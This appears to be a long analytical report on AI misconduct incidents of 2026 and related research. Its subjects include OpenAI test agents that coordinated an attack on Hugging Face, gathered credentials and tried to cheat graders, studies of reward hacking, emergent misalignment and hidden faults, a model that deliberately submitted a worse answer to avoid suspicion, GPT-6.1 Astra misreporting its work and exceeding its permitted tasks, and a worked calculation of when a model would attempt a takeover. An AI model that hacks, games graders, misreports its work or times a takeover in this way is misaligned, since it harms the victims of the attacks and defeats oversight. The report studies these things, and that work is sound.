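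No agent alerted a human. A search of the transcripts found only between three and six agents that considered it. They decided against it because, for example, reporting wasn't their task or they had no way to do it. Mallen had hoped that copies of a score-seeking model would report one another if they earned a reward for it. Nobody had offered these agents a reward for reporting, so the incident doesn't test his proposal, but it suggests that developers can't expect copies to report one another without one.

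The agents also cooperated more generously than his picture of score-seekers suggests. METR saw little free-riding, and many agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks. Some helped the group by giving up their own remaining chances, although several of these agents believed they had almost none.

Other facts make the group look much less capable of overthrowing anyone. Agents got in each other's way, broke their own rules for taking turns and ignored requests to stop. When Hugging Face cut off their access, one agent thought the error meant the service was overloaded and decided to wait. The agents often tried to get past automatic security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they tried to hide from people. Neither account describes a plan to stop people from regaining control.

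Some agents still observed moral limits. A few read the board, judged the attack unethical and left. Others debated whether to email the owner of a private dataset from a hijacked account, but dropped the idea after one of them vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). That agent was willing to use stolen credentials but not to deceive a researcher by email. This could be evidence that training had given the agents some real scruples, or that those scruples were too inconsistent to rely on.

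There is no agreed scale for Cotra's "distance". Her estimate is easy to understand if it measures how many of the necessary kinds of behaviour have appeared, since the agents deceived a grader (or tried to), defeated real security and organised themselves against their developers' restrictions. But the agents were nowhere near a takeover in terms of power, since Hugging Face could shut them out by cutting off their access. The second half of the distance could also be much harder than the first. Her figure is best treated as the judgement of someone who studied the transcripts closely, and it does not show how soon a worse incident might come.

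### What training had rewarded

Redwood's researchers stress that training had probably never rewarded the strategy the agents used. This would make the attack more worrying, because developers could not expect to reduce such attacks just by removing an accidental reward for attacking other companies. If the agents combined lessons from many harmless or mildly faulty tasks into a new strategy, developers would have to predict how such lessons might combine.

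OpenAI's review of its own training makes the claim less clear-cut, because training had rewarded several parts of the strategy. One agent, which had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, broke into the environment that held the original, copied it and received a high reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a practice website that offered no way to set one. It took control of the machine to change the time and was also rewarded.

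Such probing became more common during at least one training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly steady in that run, but more serious kinds, such as passing data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this communication developed from legitimate training in teamwork and that later training reinforced it. On May 13, one agent in training had used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credential to search for a missing file. It isn't clear whether that attempt earned a reward.

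Redwood's claim therefore seems likely to be true of the strategy as a whole but doubtful for its parts. Nobody has described a training task that rewarded hundreds of agents for attacking another company to learn about a grader. But training had rewarded agents for breaking through barriers around a task and reinforced their use of improvised channels. The agents' sacrifices are harder to attribute to rewards for individual cheating, because an agent that wrecks its own task lowers its own score. They look more like teamwork extended to a group the developers never intended to exist.

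Either way, the habits spread far beyond the tasks in which the model learned them. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes an experiment in which cheating spread only to similar tasks. OpenAI's training was far larger and more varied, and included teamwork, so the two results are compatible. Together they suggest that small experiments can underestimate how far such habits will spread in a commercial laboratory.

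### The case for blaming the test

Critics blame OpenAI more than its models, pointing to the impossible tasks, disabled safeguards and poor isolation. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also blames the company's failure to act on early signs of trouble, and finds significant gaps in its monitoring and governance.

Much of the evidence supports them. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber work to measure the models' full ability. It gave some agents a far larger reasoning budget than its customers can use, and agents that worked longer were more likely to join the message board. The supposedly isolated agents all shared one package store. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the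 model had the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT normally uses. This result is preliminary and comes from the company responsible, but it fits earlier findings that clear instructions can greatly reduce cheating.

*Simulated Users & Sad AIs* guesses that models learn never to admit defeat, and the impossible tasks also lend this some support. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up on a task, and that some turned to riskier methods as they worked longer. It now plans to reward models more often for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

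All this explains how the attack became possible and why it went on for so long, but it explains less well why the agents responded to an obstacle by attacking another company. People at work often encounter locked files, broken links and impossible requests, and most of them report the problem. AI agents will encounter the same obstacles in any job. OpenAI says its training runs are so large that it struggles to ensure every training problem can be solved in the intended way.

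A hundredfold reduction also might not be enough on its own. If the number of attackers had fallen from about 700 to seven, they might never have found one another. But one agent found the exposed credentials and one was the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, so a handful could still do serious damage if they included agents able to take those steps. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face even from those few, but it would not have made the agents less willing to attack.

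### Access for a score or for its own sake

How closely the attack fits instrumental convergence depends partly on whether the agents wanted access for its own sake. METR had analysis agents sort the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the results in detail.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
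|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials more generally | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the agent's target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main reason was to understand or reach the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records. OpenAI's account instead describes the agents as mainly looking for solutions online. METR's account explains the events better, because the agents could already produce the flags and many were convinced that their tasks had no legitimate solution. In both accounts, the agents sought access to get a better score.

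Other evidence supports the same conclusion. The coordinator that had organised much of the cheating was looking for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the test targets. After other agents found none, it seemed to abandon the attack, though its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He said it was mapping out what it could do, with some caution.

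But many agents sought access before they had a specific use for it. The one that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers vaguely aimed to find useful logs and help what it called the "broader ecosystem". OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting credentials and other capabilities that might be useful to the group. This goes beyond the budget transfers in *Instrumental Choices*, which covered a known shortfall.

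It is also close to what instrumental convergence predicts, because agents with different tasks treated the same credentials as useful to them all. But those tasks all came from the same kind of test, and the agents had the same idea of what success meant. The attack shows agents gathering power as a shared resource for cheating, but it isn't good evidence that they would have wanted that power after the tests ended.

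The access lasted longer than that. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator control of it. They then gained control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the earlier agents had left the keys there for later agents to use.

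## Whether corrections remove the fault or hide it

OpenAI's repair of its package store in early July changed the agents' environment but not their tendencies. Developers can also train a model to behave differently, and the case for correcting faults early relies heavily on such training. But training can penalise only the behaviour that a grader or monitor detects, so a model penalised for cheating might learn either to stop cheating or to avoid detection.

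### How one penalty can teach two lessons

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model averages 60 points for honest work on a hard programming task. A cheat earns 100 points if it goes unnoticed and nothing if a monitor catches it. The monitor catches 90% of obvious cheats, such as deleting the tests, so these average only 10 points. It catches 20% of subtle ones, such as writing a program that handles only the cases in the tests, so these average 80. Training will soon make obvious cheating rare. Honest work then becomes the norm unless the model discovers the subtle method, in which case subtle cheating does, because it earns more points. The monitor raises fewer alarms than before in both cases.

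The developers can change this outcome by improving the monitor until it catches more than 40% of subtle cheats, because honest work then earns a higher expected reward. But a more capable model may find an even subtler way to cheat, and the same penalty could then train it to hide its cheating rather than work honestly.

A model can also learn to behave well only in the situations where training corrected it. Greenblatt of Redwood Research adds that companies not only train models but also choose between training methods. Training may reward gaming, while the company keeps the methods whose models behave well with customers. A model that games its training and then behaves well in use passes both kinds of selection. Schemers would do this, he notes, but so would other kinds of model.

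A lower rate of cheating on the test that developers trained against is therefore weak evidence that the fault is gone. Testing whether the improvement carries over to situations the correction didn't cover is more informative, especially situations like those where the model learned the fault. Researchers can also change what the model believes about its grader and check whether it still behaves well, use a test that played no part in the training, or look for signs of concealment in the network's internal activity. They have tried all of these methods, with mixed results.

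### From cheating to sabotage

How much a hidden fault matters depends partly on what other faults come with it. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated ways, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. They trained a model to write code with security holes without warning the user. The model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although the training had included none of this.

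Few companies would deliberately train a model to write insecure code, but many have accidentally rewarded cheating. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that when models learned to reward hack during training, they also began to deceive and sabotage. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, cheating spread only to similar tasks, so the wider spread isn't inevitable.

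MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the cheating models ordinary safety training, which rewards the answers that people prefer in conversation. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the misbehaviour disappeared from tests that resembled a chat, but up to 70% of the original effect remained on tests where the model worked as an agent. A company that tested its model only in chat would have concluded that the training had worked.

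Another remedy, *inoculation prompting*, did better. Developers state in the training prompt that the cheat is allowed. The model may still learn to cheat, but the technique reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that it works by breaking an association between cheating and being generally bad, which models pick up from their early training on human text. Anthropic has begun to use the technique in training Claude.

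This remedy keeps the cheating from spreading to other behavior but doesn't necessarily stop the cheating. That could still be very valuable, since a model that only cheats on coding tests is much less dangerous than one that also sabotages safety research. But the 75 to 90% reduction comes from tests without the inoculation prompt, so it doesn't show how the model behaves when its input resembles that prompt.

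### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

To test whether a remedy removed misbehaviour or only hid it, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on bad examples, applied the remedy, and confirmed that the models now passed the usual tests. They then changed the test questions slightly to resemble the bad training data.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, such as how to make money quickly. When the question was how to make money quickly in the maritime industry, 4.3% of its answers were misaligned. When a user mentioned feeling bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% were.

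The table shows four other experiments. The rates are shares of misaligned answers, except in the last row, which gives the share of answers in which the model said its name was Hitler.

| Remedy | Bad training data | Rate without a cue | Rate with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix in harmless examples, here 80% of the total (GPT-4o) | Insecure code | Under 0.4% | 22.3%, when asked to format answers as code |
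| Train on 10,000 harmless examples afterwards (GPT-4o) | Insecure code | Near zero | 0.41%, with the same request |
| Have users say that the code is for teaching (GPT-4.1) | Insecure code | Near zero | 7.1%, when the question mentions a class |
| Inoculation prompt (GPT-4.1) | Answers that fit Hitler's biography | At most 1% in seven of ten training runs | Nearly 100%, with the inoculation prompt |

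Some of these results are more worrying than others. Later training on harmless examples nearly removed the fault, even in the situation designed to bring it back. The remaining rate was 0.41%, compared with 25% for a model trained on a mixture that was nine-tenths insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues are right that a standard test would have missed the remaining fault, but a developer might reasonably consider the repair largely successful.

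The Hitler experiment is harder to dismiss. Its training data included ordinary facts, such as a favourite composer, that together pointed to Hitler. Without inoculation, 31% of the model's answers to a question about its name identified it as Hitler. The inoculation prompt was an instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when role-playing. Training with it suppressed the persona in most runs when the prompt was absent, but the persona almost always appeared when the prompt was restored. An instruction *never* to adopt an unexpected character could also bring the persona back. So could a request to be funny when role-playing, which had no effect in some training runs but produced Hitler up to 90% of the time in others.

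Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model learns its bad behaviour in two parts, one general and one tied to features of the training examples. The remedies mostly remove the general part. When a cue activates the rest, the model misbehaves as broadly as it would have without the remedy, including on subjects unrelated to the cue.

The experiments by Dubiński and colleagues differ from a company's training in ways that probably exaggerate the problem. Most of the models learned by imitating answers they had not written, while in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own false answers to trivia questions, the inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when it learned from another model's, and prompts that merely resembled the inoculation prompt no longer had any effect. Including written reasoning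 in the training data also reduced the rate of misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt, from 18.4% to 3.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning, so the size of the problem in commercial models remains unknown.

The gap may widen if companies train models on real projects, as Greenblatt and Mallen expect. With a practice task, a developer can add the inoculation prompt and let the model try again. A customer's project can't always be repeated, so the developer would have to attach the prompt afterwards to actions the model took without it. Greenblatt expects inoculation to work less well then, and an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues supports him. They rewrote old episodes to include a statement that hacking was acceptable and trained a model on the results. The model still became misaligned, especially in agent tasks.

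Newer variants of inoculation can still leave misbehaviour that some prompts bring out. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a method that teaches the model an invented word to mark situations where bad behaviour is expected. Every cue containing the word raised misalignment, and a prompt that negated the inoculation often did too. The model had apparently associated the behaviour more with the word itself than with its meaning.

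Developers might at least be able to predict which prompts are risky. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt revives more of the suppressed behaviour when the network's internal activity resembles its activity under the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicts the revival better than similarity in wording does. But developers can use it only if they know which prompt to compare with, and they wouldn't know that if the fault came from a batch of faulty tasks that nobody noticed.

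### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A reward-seeking model behaves the same as an honest one as long as the grader rewards honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to tell the two apart. It is also the source of the result Rogero describes about o3 favouring its grader.

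The obvious test is to state in the prompt that the grader wants one thing and the user another. This often fails because capable models recognise that they are being tested. In one case, a model gave the right answer by siding with the users, but it did so because it thought graders would reward that choice, which was the motive the researchers were trying to detect.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs through training. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as news articles, staff memos and academic papers, describing what different parties preferred. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which OpenAI's grader favoured double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leaders favoured single ones, and another copy on documents with these preferences reversed. The documents never showed an AI acting on the preferences. If each copy then used the quotation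 marks its supposed grader favoured, the researchers could conclude that the grader influenced the model more than the leaders did.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on models that they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests it indicated that a model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They give several possible reasons, including that the original model already favoured the grader.

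They then applied the method to four stages of a training run for o3, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's preference for the grader over users, OpenAI's leaders and European law grew during training. Its preferences among the other three changed relatively little, which makes it less likely that later versions had just become better at absorbing whatever the documents claimed.

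A test involving a lie gave the clearest result. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

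The late version was far less honest than the early version when it expected dishonesty to be rewarded, but it kept its word more often when it expected the grader to favor honesty. A developer who tested both in a setting where honesty obviously counted would have judged the late version more trustworthy. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

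Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research had taught gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On short programming tasks, that training raised the average difference between copies with opposite beliefs about the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. The documents concerned programming style and did not mention the cheating, so the model seems to have learned something broader than how to edit test files. In a second model, Kimi K2.5, the increase was much smaller, from 2 to 15 points.

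The o3 evidence comes from a single training run on mostly short tasks, and that version of the model was never released to the public. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their documents extensively before the method worked, so if it found no effect in another model, the result would be hard to interpret. Still, they showed that reinforcement learning can make a model's good behaviour depend more on what it thinks its grader wants. If a developer then penalises dishonesty, the penalty may change only the model's belief about what the grader wants.

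Developers can look for a hidden fault by reading a model's reasoning, but this becomes less reliable if they also use the reasoning in training. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to keep cheating while leaving the intention out of its written reasoning. Commercial models have already shown signs of calculation that they don't write down. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. They also cite a Claude Mythos model that gained access to the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

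### Improvement from one model to the next

Cheating has nonetheless become less common in some newer models, as Thaman found with Claude Sonnet. Anthropic describes steady progress in its system cards (the reports that companies publish with new models). In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, it called the model its best-aligned release by a significant margin, on essentially every dimension it could measure. Greenblatt, a critic of these reports, concedes that blatant cheating seems to have been much worse in models before Opus 4.5. Anthropic may have been improving steadily from a low starting point.

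He gives several reasons for caution. Companies train and adjust their models to do well on the measures they report, so those measures may improve more than behaviour elsewhere. Fixed tests also become easier for each new model, while misconduct is most common on work near the limit of a model's ability. He cites results from the Mythos Preview card, including a rate of about 20% for cheating on impossible tasks despite clear instructions not to. This was similar to the rate for earlier models, although he assumes that Anthropic had been trying to reduce it.

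The change from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a fault has been removed or hidden. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.6 left tasks badly unfinished much less often. But Opus 4.5 had tended to stop as it approached the limit on how much text it could process at once, and that limit is five times as large for Opus 4.6. He thinks the larger limit accounts for most of the improvement, and that the underlying tendency fell only moderately. The fault could therefore return on longer tasks, though for users whose tasks never get that long, the larger limit solves the problem in practice.

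### Automated repair

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a paper connected with Anthropic, makes a stronger case for correction. In the study, teams of AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten common faults, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and reward hacking. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, devising ways to train it out of a small open-weight model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

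Each proposed method got about half an hour of training on a single chip. The agents then saw the model's scores on three to five tests of the fault, but never the questions. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also held back one more test, which they did not tell the agents about.

The leading method reduced the fault on this hidden test in all ten cases. Methods chosen for further testing also worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. In conversations with Petri, an automated auditor that invents situations to provoke bad behaviour, the repaired models did better for almost every fault. A superficial repair should not produce these results. The improvement did not carry over in this way when agents worked towards a single test, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered.

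The fixes reduced faults but did not eliminate them. In comparison runs on flattery, the complete system closed between 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model's scores and perfect ones. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for fixing one of seven faults. The agents' best methods beat the best human idea for every fault, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues do not consider the comparison fair, because the people had no chance to test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 noisy scores.

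A further experiment came closer to what companies would need. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its safety training. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65% on Petri's audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, Petri was no longer an independent check, because the agent was working directly towards a better Petri score. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model more aware of being tested, which rules out one easy way to raise the score without fixing the faults.

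Unlike the hard cases, the ten faults were ones researchers already knew how to measure. The reward-hacking experiment used a 2-billion-parameter model and quick tests. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face worked for days, cooperated, and fabricated evidence for a grader they had imagined. No existing benchmark would have led an automated researcher to look for that combination. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new or rare faults may have no benchmark, and that faults which emerge only over days of work would be slow and expensive to study. They also did not check whether their repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which was the stage at which the grader's influence grew in o3.

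A monitor and a second review confirmed that the automated researchers also cheated, in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight it tried to hide from the reviewer that its plan was forbidden. None of the 39 became a reported result. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so a model more intent on its score might evade detection better.

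*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how using AIs to do alignment research could fail even if none of them sabotaged it. Some of the most important safety questions, such as whether the evidence shows that a new model is safe, require judgements that people cannot easily check. The AIs could make the same mistake repeatedly without any person or other AI noticing. Developers would then release the next model in the false belief that they had made it safe, whereas if the research had simply failed to find a solution, they would at least know about the danger.

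The good result still matters despite this argument. If agents can handle every fault that has a decent test with little effort, human researchers can concentrate on the faults that don't have one. The result supports Shah's view that much safety research consists of experiments on current models, and that AI can speed up this research. It gives much less support for relying on AI in the areas where Greenblatt finds that AI does its worst work.

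### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

Correcting one fault can also make another worse. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond the tasks it was permitted to do without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

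Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was also better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. In some cases it kept going by using outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles. Rewarding persistence can turn a model that gives up too easily into one that never gives up, which is also a fault. OpenAI had not yet established that this had happened here, and planned to investigate the cause.

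The decision is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a release because of such faults. The deception also showed up in OpenAI's own tests, which is mildly reassuring because a model skilled at hiding its faults would have passed them. But OpenAI had been working on these problems since at least the July attack, and its next model was worse in both respects than the one before.

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI will keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. This might remove the deception, but it could also teach the model to write reports that merely satisfy whoever grades them. A lower deception score on the same internal tests would not show which had happened. OpenAI could learn more by comparing the model's reports with complete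 records of its actions on long tasks unlike those used in the new training.

### A forecast due in April 2027

Greenblatt's predictions from April 2026 offer a partial test of how well ordinary correction works. He gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour he had described, such as overselling and stopping early, would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using the models. He gave about a 45% chance that it would be almost completely eliminated. This leaves about a 30% chance that the behaviour would not be greatly reduced and would still be among the main obstacles.

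The forecast applies to tasks that are as hard for the models of 2027 as his projects were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The tasks must also be as hard to check and as far from the developer's intended uses, and they must give the models as much independence relative to what the models can manage. A new model that behaves perfectly on his old tasks would not be enough.

He was more confident that models would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling their work. GPT-6.1 Astra, which appeared about halfway through the year, fits this pattern because it finished more of its tasks but was less truthful about what it had done. But it is only one model, and OpenAI did not release it.

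Greenblatt also thought it very likely that similar faults would persist in the work that is hardest to check, where experts often disagree and judging an answer is nearly as difficult as producing one. He expected commercial pressure to help less with this work. Companies might collect better data for the tasks that speed up their own research, or concentrate on research whose results are easy to measure. Either could make AI far more useful to them without improving its work on confusing questions about safety.

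If the faults have largely gone by April 2027, both from work that is easy to check and from work that is hard to check, the case for correction will be much stronger, and Greenblatt will have been wrong about the part that worries him most. If they are still common even on work that customers can check, commercial pressure will have been weaker than he and the optimists expected. Greenblatt thinks the most likely result is a large improvement that stops where checking becomes difficult. That would settle less, because it would show that companies can correct what they can measure, which few people on either side deny.

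The outcome will be hard to judge because he set no numerical threshold and drew his evidence mostly from his own projects. For the hardest work, someone would first have to build a test of whether an answer is good when experts can't agree, which he expects to be difficult.

A clean result would also be ambiguous. Greenblatt describes two imaginary futures that look the same from outside: "Easyland", where training has produced well-behaved models, and "Lurkville", where the models are schemers that nobody has caught. He thinks people could tell they were in Easyland if they had good reason to believe the models could not scheme without giving themselves away, for instance because the models could do little complex reasoning without writing it down. Good behaviour in April 2027 will therefore be more reassuring if models still do their difficult thinking in words people can read, and if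 developers have not trained them to make those words look innocent.

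## Whether serious failures will be noticed and acted on in time

Greenblatt's "Lurkville" is only possible if AI systems can keep their aims hidden for as long as people are able to stop them. AI safety researchers argued about this in the time of GPT-3, years before the failures of 2026, when they discussed Evan Hubinger's *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*.

### Why a deceptive system might wait

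Hubinger, an alignment researcher, expected the first advanced AI systems to be very alike, perhaps sharing nearly all their internal settings. He thought adapting a general system to a particular job would not change whether it was aligned, so either nearly all the systems would be aligned or nearly all would be misaligned in the same way. If the first one was deceptive and its developers missed this in training, the many similar systems could easily coordinate. They would wait for the best moment to act against people together, so there would probably be no smaller failure beforehand to warn people.

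Rohin Shah replied that this assumed a discontinuity after all, because AI systems as a group would go from barely deceiving anyone to carrying out a coordinated takeover, with nothing in between. Another participant disagreed, arguing that AI systems could improve smoothly at taking control, at deceiving people, and at judging whether a takeover attempt would succeed. If deception and judgement matured first, the first attempt would probably succeed, because no system would try before it was ready. Sailors planning a mutiny similarly keep quiet until enough of the crew is on their side, even though neither their skill nor their loyalty changes suddenly.

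Shah conceded that people might never see a failed takeover before a successful one, but he didn't think this mattered much. He expected systems to deceive people for smaller ends, such as an AI that tricks a chief executive into handing over the company's money. The other participant answered that the executive would try to get the money back and shut the AI down, so a system with bigger plans would leave the money alone. Shah replied that by that logic, no human would ever deceive another until they could take over the world.

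Shah's comparison refutes the claim that no deception will be visible, but it works less well for a system with one large, distant goal. Such a system has a reason to avoid small deceptions that could expose it, much as a spy has a reason to keep perfect accounts and an embezzler doesn't. Catching systems that deceive for small gains therefore shows that deception happens, but it is little evidence of how many others are hiding a larger goal.

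The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 partly fit Hubinger's picture, since most were copies of one model and they cooperated readily. But they attacked without waiting, while the company could still shut them out, which fits Shah's expectation better. The attack doesn't test Hubinger's prediction about systems with long-term aims, though, because these agents seem to have been pursuing a score on their current task and would have gained nothing by waiting.

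### Models that expect to be replaced

Hubinger allowed that a deceptive system unsure of its strength might still make an early attempt if it expected to lose its chance, for example because its developers were about to replace it. This exception looks more important now that companies retrain and replace their models so often. Models' abilities are also uneven, and one that is excellent at hacking but poor at judging its chances of success might try too soon.

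Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of seizing control if it tries now and would have a 60% chance in a year, but has only a 10% chance of still being in use by then. Waiting gives it a 6% chance of success, so it does better to act now, and it will probably fail visibly. If it also believes that any replacement has a 50% chance of sharing its goals, it would expect a 55% chance that some system with those goals is in place next year. Waiting would then have a 33% chance of success, which makes it the better choice.

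Frequent replacement therefore produces clumsy early attempts only if models don't expect their successors to pursue the same goals. Hubinger thought successors probably would have similar goals, while Shah saw no reason why misaligned goals should be the same from one system to the next. This disagreement is unresolved, and it affects how much rapid release schedules should reassure people.

### What counts as a warning

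Some of the disagreement was about what counts as a warning shot, so people who expected the same events could still disagree about whether there would be any. Shah counted anything that could help experts agree that a danger was real, including faults that developers catch in the laboratory. He even counted the CoastRunners boat as a minor warning shot. Hubinger counted only obvious real-world harm caused by a deployed model. He said that studying reactor meltdowns in a laboratory is different from having Chernobyl as an example. The third participant had assumed that a warning shot would have to kill someone or do millions of dollars of damage, yet was "pretty confident that evidence of danger will abound".

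Shah then estimated the odds of warnings of different sizes, assuming that capability doesn't jump, that AI systems able to cause the damage already do a lot of the world's work, and that nobody has solved the problem by then.

| Size of warning | One of Shah's examples | His probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, mostly embarrassing | A cleaning robot sweeps dust under the rug, knowing its owner would object | 95% |
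| Moderate, comparable to a crime | An AI in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major, with a lot of damage | An AI blows up an "enemy building" and hides the plan from its own users | 60% |
| A failed attempt to take over the world | An AI tries to release an engineered pandemic | 20% |

The July attack belongs at least in the second row. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* describes it as the first known case in which a company lost control of its AIs so badly that they did something that would be a serious felony for a human. The public reaction was closer to what the third row describes, but the damage was not. The attack is a doubtful case under Hubinger's definition, because OpenAI was testing the agents and had not deployed them, and investigators found little sign that the agents were hiding from people. His prediction about deceptive systems has not been refuted, but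 anyone who expected no alarming failure of any kind before a catastrophe was wrong.

The third participant thought smaller warnings would make institutions only moderately more careful, and that it would take something like a failed takeover to change their behaviour much. Shah thought smaller warnings would be enough to make them much more careful.

### Getting used to failures

Whether an event counts as a warning shot depends on what people conclude from it. Warning shots do little harm by definition, so some people will see a narrow escape and others will see evidence that the danger was overblown. Early attempts at manipulation or sabotage are also likely to look amateurish. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened its users in 2023, many people found it funny because it obviously couldn't carry out the threats. Microsoft patched the behaviour, and people kept joking about it after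 they had stopped worrying. Investigators of industrial accidents often find a long series of earlier faults that staff had learned to live with because nothing bad had happened yet. Mallen fears that AI developers will learn to tolerate faults in the same way.

Something like this may have happened before July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR's report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents had broken out of test environments, faked results or tried to hide what they had done. The report drew on information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so the companies could have known about the pattern. A month later, OpenAI's on-call staff saw agents using the package store as a message board and let the test continue.

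So far, the public has not become indifferent. 80,000 Hours cites a YouGov poll from September in which half of Americans said they were concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. But habituation takes time, and a few months of heavy news coverage is too short a period to tell whether people will still pay attention after dozens of break-ins.

### How long the incidents stayed hidden

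People can respond to a failure, or grow used to it, only after they hear about it. The table shows when several incidents happened and when the public learned of them. The dates come from 80,000 Hours, Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) and Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026).

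| Incident | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models break into three organisations | From April | July 30 |
| OpenAI agents attack RubyGems, a software service | About May | September 11 |
| OpenAI agents make roughly 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki | May and June | September 4 |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July | July 21 (OpenAI's part in it) |
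| An Anthropic model sends a false homicide report to the Philadelphia police | July | October |
| An Anthropic model submits 20 US visa applications | May and August | October 9 |

The Hugging Face attack became known much faster than the other incidents, largely because the victim noticed the break-in and announced it. Most of the other incidents took two to five months to become known. Independent researchers, not OpenAI, published the evidence about the wiki, which agents had repurposed to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

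These are publication dates, and the companies may have known earlier. According to Infobae, the technology site Ars Technica observed that both Anthropic and OpenAI had delayed some of their reports. But the table also omits any failures nobody has found yet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

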